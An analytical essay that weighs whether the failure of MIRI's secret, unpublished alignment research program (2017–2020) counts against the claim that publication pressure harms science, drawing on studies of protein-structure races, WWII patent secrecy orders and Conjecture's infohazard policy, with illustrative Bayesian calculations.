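To test this, Hill and Stein needed to estimate how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They predicted citations from facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. These predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how the papers ranked by citations. They measured quality with three technical scores: the level of detail in the experimental data, how well the model fitted data set aside for checking, and how many parts of the protein's backbone bent at implausible angles. The archive calculates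 or checks these scores itself, so authors cannot improve them by careful wording.

The main sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were about 60 percent more likely to involve a race, though races were uncommon in both groups. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

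The structures of important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule made little difference, but size captures only some of the difficulty. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, the gap in quality shrank to about half a standard deviation, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Their measure of speed also leaves out the time spent growing protein crystals, which is often the slowest step, so the evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on haste.

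Structural genomics groups are the closest comparison to MIRI's situation. The US government funds them to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins, so that later researchers can solve related ones more easily. Their scientists care less about journals and about being first. Only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. If quality fell with importance only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall as steeply for these groups as for others. Hill and Stein found that it fell less steeply, which points to competition as a cause.

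In a survey experiment, they also asked researchers from several sciences about hypothetical projects and varied how competitive each project seemed. The researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when they thought they had many competitors. These are survey answers, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to proteins.

Other scientists eventually repair most of the damage by solving the same structures again. This usually requires a completely new experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on the assumptions.

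These results show that pressure to publish first makes work worse, but they don't support the other part of the complaint, that it drives scientists away from important problems. In structural biology it seems to do the opposite, since the most important proteins attracted the most competition. But a protein has a definite shape, and everyone can tell when somebody has found it, so a scientist can expect a paper at the end, unlike someone working on a confused concept. Hill and Stein chose structural biology partly because its quality scores are objective, and they doubted that anyone could rank papers in economics or mathematics the same way.

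The structural genomics scientists also did not choose their problems freely, because their funders set their mission. Like MIRI's researchers, they had little need to publish journal articles, but they put their structures in the archive where anyone could use and criticize them. The Hughes scientists also worked openly, so neither study can show how secrecy affects research.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

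The evidence on secrecy comes from inventors whom the US government forced to keep their work secret. In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might endanger public safety or defense. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. By the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. It canceled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, leaving fewer than 800 in force, most of them on nuclear energy.

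Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that common end date to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with public ones from the same field and year, and looked at whether the secret ones did better when they had been secret for less time. He needed this variation in duration because the officials had picked out important inventions to keep secret, and those patents went on to receive more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

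For firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one later citation than those from 1940, after adjustment for field and year. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern. Firms' citations of their own earlier patents didn't show it either, which makes sense because a secrecy order did not hide an invention from the firm that made it.

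Secrecy seems to have delayed later work more than it prevented it. Patents kept secret longer received fewer citations from inventions filed three or four years after them, but the difference faded for inventions filed later. Gross describes a missing generation of inventions that would have built on the secret ones. The effect was clearest in whether a patent received at least one or two citations, and he could not detect it at higher citation counts. Inventors may therefore have built on the most influential inventions despite the secrecy.

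Firms with government research contracts showed no detectable loss, and neither did firms overall. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers. This may be why they suffered less, and if so, sharing with a small, trusted circle preserved much of the benefit of openness. But contractors also had the government as a customer, which gave them a reason to continue even if no one else could see their work.

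Secrecy may also have changed what firms worked on. Firms with a high share of secret patents in a field were less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. These firms may have stopped inventing in the field or just stopped applying for patents. Gross leans toward the first explanation, because large firms would probably have reacted more strongly if firms had only changed how they protected their inventions.

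The secrecy orders did keep the inventions hidden. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books jumped after 1945, when the orders ended. The damage to invention as a whole may have been small, since the fields with the most orders grew quickly before and after the war. But he had no good comparison group to test this.

This is good evidence that hiding finished inventions delays the people who would have built on them, but it is less relevant to a voluntary policy like MIRI's. The firms lost patent rights and sales as well as readers, and some probably changed fields as a result. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that one inventor had learned from the other. Most importantly, Gross measured the effect on later inventions, whereas Soares had argued that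 secrecy would help the people inside think. The patent records cannot show whether secrecy helped engineers come up with better ideas.

### Conjecture's secrecy policy

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, works on a subject closer to MIRI's but provides much weaker evidence. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets rules for information that could do harm if it spread. Staff must label every project secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private projects only with selected groups. They may discuss public projects with anyone, but should use discretion. Anyone in doubt asks the project's leader or an appointed coordinator.

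The company's main reason is that "trust does not scale", which it supports with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. That chance rises to 74 percent if each person's is 99 percent, and falls to 4 percent if each person's is 90 percent. With five people at 95 percent, it is about 77 percent, so keeping the group small helps a great deal. The calculation assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but people who share an office and a culture may all be careful or all be careless.

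Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* goes further and says that, ideally, people who do not need to know should not learn how many secret projects there are or who works on them. Jessica Taylor remembered a similar rule from MIRI's early period of secrecy. But Conjecture also asks its staff for "meta-honesty", which means that staff who are asked directly should admit that a policy prevents them from answering and explain why the policy exists.

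Conjecture's rules therefore restrict sharing among colleagues more than MIRI's 2018 policy did. Staff must consider who needs to know before telling anyone, even inside the company. This protects secrets better, but it loses much of the free discussion that Soares wanted from closed research.

In June 2023 a group of anonymous critics, writing as Omega, published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs: Conjecture* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought most of Conjecture's public research was of low quality, especially given the roughly $10 million it had raised from investors. They also doubted its newer plan to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps people can follow, and they advised researchers to consider working elsewhere. Like MIRI's donors, the critics could judge an organization's research only by what it had released.

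At least one piece of Conjecture's public research proved useful. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a neural network's tangled activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. Within a year researchers elsewhere, including at Anthropic, had applied the method to language models. Sharkey left in 2023 and helped found another safety organization, Apollo Research. Conjecture's founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour later took up public campaigning as well, and in 2024 they helped write *The Compendium*, a long argument against the race to build superintelligence.

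The report on sparse autoencoders shows that a company with strict rules can still publish early when it considers a project safe, but it cannot show whether the secret projects did better or worse. Conjecture also had investors, so its researchers may have faced pressure to build products in place of pressure to publish.

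## How strongly the failure counts against the complaint

Although MIRI never meant its unpublished program to test the complaint about publication pressure, the program has the parts of an experiment. It has a change, an expected result, a comparison, and someone to judge the outcome, but all four are weak.

The test depends on removing the need to publish, but MIRI had little such need to begin with. Larks, in *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), described the institute's subject as mathematics "unlikely to be produced by academics". The researchers were also self-selected. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* recounts that Jessica Taylor decided against a doctorate and turned down a better-paid research job at Google before joining in 2015. Donors were the other source of pressure, and the program was already most of a year old when MIRI (2017) announced in December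 that it had passed its third and last fundraising target.

If the complaint is right, researchers freed from publication pressure will choose harder problems and succeed at them more often. MIRI's staff had already chosen hard, unfashionable problems before 2017, so their choice of another one is little evidence about the effect of removing the pressure. A single attempt can hardly test whether removing it made them succeed more often.

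The right comparison would be with a group like MIRI that tried to replace gradient descent while publishing everything, but no such group exists. MIRI's own earlier record is a weaker comparison. Taylor later wrote that she did not believe the private research was as good as the earlier public research, but she had seen almost none of it and allowed that disillusionment might have affected her view. The timing also makes this comparison unfair, because logical induction came out in September 2016, just before the program began, and a group that has just had its best result will usually do less well in the next few years whatever it changes. MIRI's open researchers are another possible comparison, but in late 2018 MIRI itself called several examples of their recent work "relatively small".

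Soares and Yudkowsky judged the outcome of a program that had grown partly from their own ideas. That gave them more reason to excuse it than to condemn it, so their verdict is good evidence that the results were poor. But they were judging whether they still had enough hope in the work, given how soon they expected AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 40 years might have called the same work slow rather than a failure. MIRI had not announced beforehand what result, by what date, would count as failure.

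### Five changes at once

While MIRI was freeing its researchers from the need to publish, it also made their work secret, shifted toward engineering, hired different kinds of people, put barriers between colleagues and became more anxious about time. Any of these changes could have ruined the program, so its failure does not show that publication pressure is harmless elsewhere.

Secrecy kept out critics, and internal barriers kept researchers from seeing that they faced the same difficulties. A deadline can also end a sound project too early. The move to engineering added another risk, since people who are good at proving theorems may be bad at running a software project, whether or not they have to publish papers.

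MIRI's hiring criteria changed considerably. When Abram Demski was about to join, Malo Bourgon said MIRI was giving priority to recruits who could write well and quickly. By November 2018, Soares wanted people "who natively think in math or code", at the level of a very good Google programmer, and did not require a doctorate or any research experience. Such recruits may be excellent engineers and still need years to learn to work on a problem that nobody can state clearly.

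A group could make or skip each of the five changes, which gives 32 possible combinations. Separating the changes' effects would require results from many groups with different combinations, and the unpublished program provides results from only one. Because MIRI made the changes gradually, between 2017 and 2019, a monthly record of progress might have shown whether the work slowed after any of them, but MIRI has not published one.

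### What a failure can show

The weight of a failure depends on how likely success was. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the complaint is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, a group freed from publication pressure has a 20 percent chance of success, and if it is false, the chance is 5 percent. The group fails. The chance that the complaint is true is now

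(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

The failure has moved the person from 50 percent to 46. Now suppose the chances of success were 60 percent and 15 percent. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.32.

| Chance of success if the complaint is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after failure | Belief after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 46% | 80% |
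| 60% | 15% | 32% | 80% |

A success would have been equally strong evidence for the complaint in both cases, because success is four times as likely if the complaint is true as if it is false. A failure is much stronger evidence against the complaint in the second case, because the person had good reason to expect success. MIRI's failure is therefore weak evidence against the complaint if the people who make it always described such research as a long shot, and stronger evidence if they promised that freedom would bring results.

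MIRI's 2018 statements support the more optimistic figures. Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion in time to help the people who would build AGI. He told applicants that several researchers thought the work had a significant chance of improving humanity's prospects of survival. But he was recruiting, and he was more cautious elsewhere in the same post. He called the goal difficult, admitted that many ways of looking for new foundations are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", and claimed only that MIRI's own had a chance of working. A reader could reasonably take these statements to imply a chance of success anywhere from 10 to 50 percent.

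His optimism also had little to do with publishing. He thought the research could succeed at MIRI at that time because the institute had cleared up confusions before, its staff shared a taste for getting foundations right, their ideas were becoming easier to connect and apply, and the success of machine learning had made the field lively. He treated freedom from an audience as a minor benefit. If he was too hopeful, the failure counts mainly against his judgment of the research.

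The two chances of success should therefore be much closer together when testing the complaint itself. Suppose MIRI's program had a 15 percent chance of success if publication pressure does no harm, and a 20 percent chance if it does harm and MIRI escaped it. Failure then lowers a 50 percent belief in the complaint only to about 48 percent. The other changes, such as secrecy, weaken the evidence further. If secrecy halved the chance of success in either case, the figures of 60 and 15 percent would become 30 and 7.5, and failure would lower the belief to 43 percent instead of 32.

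The program's failure is therefore weak evidence against the complaint on any plausible figures, and how weak depends partly on why it failed. Soares named poor execution, the difficulty of the problem and a wrong theory as possible causes, but others have suggested explanations he left out.

### Too hard for anyone

One of Soares's historical examples shows how long even very able people can take to solve a problem. He wrote that Archimedes used intuition to do useful work in both branches of calculus, thousands of years before one person could simply teach it to another. If alignment is like this, MIRI's researchers could have had good ideas and no referees to please, and still have finished nothing by 2020.

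Researchers who do publish have not solved alignment either, and gradient descent still produces the leading AI systems. Both facts support the explanation that the problem was too hard for anyone. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy announcement agreed that technical solutions were "very unlikely" to come fast enough. But a problem can take too long to solve by a particular deadline without being too hard for anyone to solve. MIRI's program was also small and short.

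MIRI kept its approach private, so nobody else could try it. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that people were afraid to suggest ideas that were strange enough because they imagined MIRI had already tried something similar, failed, and not written it up. If so, secrecy reduced the number of independent attempts that could have shown whether others would fail too.

If success was almost impossible, the failure is almost no evidence about publication pressure. Suppose the chance of success was 1 percent if the complaint is right and half a percent if it is wrong. Someone who thought the complaint was 50 percent likely to be right before the failure would still think so afterward, after rounding. But this explanation also weakens the complaint. People who make it want researchers to be free to work on hard problems because they think some of those problems can be solved. If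 nobody can solve the most important ones, a system that steers researchers toward easier problems does less damage.

### Losing critics to gain freedom

Publication pressure could be harmful and a closed group could still do worse than an open one, if it loses more from the absence of critics than it gains from the freedom. Suppose a group with outside readers needs six months to discover that a direction is hopeless, and a group without them needs a year. In three years the open group tries six directions and the closed group tries three. Suppose also that freedom from publishing leads the closed group to better ideas, so that each has an 8 percent chance of working, against 5 percent for the open group. The chance that at least one succeeds is

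- 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent for the open group,
- 1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22 percent for the closed group.

The closed group chooses better problems, as the complaint implies, and succeeds less often.

The best evidence that this can happen comes from Vivek Hebbar's closed team at MIRI in 2022 and 2023. Thomas Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard an outsider's criticism sooner. In the comments on the account by Bird Concept and colleagues, he added that some of the team's work concerned symbolic reasoning, the approach of early AI, and that the team could have talked to people still working in that tradition. The team studied programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, well enough to write one from scratch, but it read only a few papers and did not look at neighboring areas such as logic. Kwa had the impression that most symbolic AI had failed, but even afterward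 he had no good idea why. A specialist could probably have explained this to him in an afternoon without learning anything dangerous about AGI.

That team was young and worked after the unpublished program had failed. The program had more experienced people, such as Edward Kmett. Outside criticism might also have been slow to help. Soares wrote that many people who came to find MIRI's outlook convincing had first thought it weird or wrong, and took months or years to change their minds. If useful criticism takes that long to prepare, three years of openness would have produced little of it. But readers who stay until they are convinced are the least likely to object to MIRI's basic assumptions, so MIRI had reason to listen to people who had not yet accepted them.

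The Forum writer proposed a way to keep both secrecy and criticism. The best researchers would work in one organization, "open on the inside, closed to the outside", with several small teams pursuing different approaches. Members could discuss everything with each other, and since the teams would not share a theory, each could criticize the others. The writer thought MIRI could have become this organization but had fallen short. The 2018 policy let colleagues talk more freely with each other, but few of them disagreed about fundamentals.

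The writer admitted some of the difficulties with this plan. The field may not have the money or time for many approaches, and large organizations tend to decay. A closed annual conference, or more of the local groups that study MIRI's problems, might bring some of the same benefits without a large institution. Protecting secrets can also require keeping research from some of the organization's own staff. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a 2017 document that MIRI released later, lists what a trustworthy project to build AGI would need. One requirement is "research closure", the ability to keep research within a trustworthy section so that it does not get out by default. If that section is only part of the staff, the rest cannot criticize its work.

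Of the explanations offered, this one makes the failure count least against the complaint, because publication pressure could still be as harmful as critics say. But the direct evidence for it concerns a different team, and nobody outside MIRI can point to an error in the unpublished program that a reader would have caught.

### The wrong agenda

MIRI may have chosen a bad line of research. The new program looked very different from agent foundations, but Soares described it as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles. He warned that anyone who wasn't excited about logical induction or MIRI's decision theories probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Both programs assumed that people will learn to align AI by clearing up basic concepts. If that assumption was wrong, moving from theorems to software would not have helped.

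Open Philanthropy's advisors had raised a similar doubt in 2016. Soares believed that developers could reach AGI by trial and improvement without understanding how it worked, as evolution had produced human intelligence. An alternative to gradient descent would therefore have had to be ready, and attractive enough for developers to adopt, before the existing methods produced AGI. MIRI was not trying to match those methods in speed or ease of use.

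None of this proves the theory wrong. Many people at MIRI still had some hope for it, and they stopped long before any developer could have refused to adopt the results. The success of deep learning shows that AGI may arrive without new foundations, but making such an AGI safe may still require them.

The complaint is that publication pressure discourages people from working on hard problems. This can be true even if researchers who are free of that pressure choose the wrong agenda. One commenter, describing how the matter looked to MIRI, thought the best way to find a promising direction was for hundreds of people to try hundreds of angles, because nobody knows in advance which will work. Most of them would spend years on something that fails, so they would need employers who accept this. But if researchers choose badly when nobody reviews their plans, some of what people call publication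 pressure may be useful advice. Academic reviewers would probably have told MIRI to work on neural networks. That advice might have saved MIRI three years, even if the reviewers gave it for poor reasons, such as fashion.

### Haste and reputation

Perhaps MIRI's researchers were still under pressure, from a sense of emergency rather than from referees. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential". A date by which AGI might arrive affects a researcher deciding whether to continue a project much as the end of a grant does. Both encourage work that can finish in time and discourage research that goes years without visible progress.

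Anna Salamon, who was on MIRI's board in 2018, later made a general argument against working in this state of mind. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she wrote that people facing an emergency should ask how long it will last and how well they know what to do about it. Someone who will lose their home without a mortgage payment knows exactly what is needed, so it can make sense for them to work long hours at a dull job that leaves no energy for anything else. People who don't understand their situation that well should mostly maintain their general abilities, by reading widely, trying new skills and seeing friends, because they can't tell which ability they will need. She thought AI risk was a problem of this second kind, whether the worst danger was two years away or more than thirty.

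If Salamon's argument applies to MIRI, haste probably did more harm than good to deconfusion research in particular, since the whole purpose of that research is to develop an understanding that nobody yet has. Salamon added that people make worse decisions when rushed. But she was writing about burnout across AI safety and effective altruism, and did not say that it had damaged the unpublished program. She also allowed that an emergency can free people from habits, for example by leading them to attempt research that might bring new insights instead of research that feels predictable. MIRI's decision to look for entirely new foundations could be a case of this.

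Reputation is the other possible substitute for publication pressure. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor says executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected organization that ran workshops with it. When she doubted that AGI would arrive soon, someone in the community told her she must think herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She notes that Yudkowsky would have rejected this argument. Salamon also thought some people's beliefs about AI safety came partly from social incentives, such as a local story that working at a certain place would help.

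In a small group with respected leaders, a researcher may find it harder than a journal referee would to say that the main project rests on a mistake. But Taylor's account covers 2015 to 2017, and her disputes were more about forecasts and institutions than about the choice of research problems. The most respected people at MIRI also announced the failure themselves, when they could have delayed doing so for years.

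Haste and concern for reputation reward different work than publication pressure does. A researcher can satisfy referees by solving an easy problem well, but that would not reassure someone who believes AGI may kill everyone unless somebody solves the hard one. Haste may have cut the attempt short, but it did not push MIRI's leaders toward easier topics when they gave up on the program. If every worry about time or standing counted as publication pressure, no group of people could be free enough to test the complaint.
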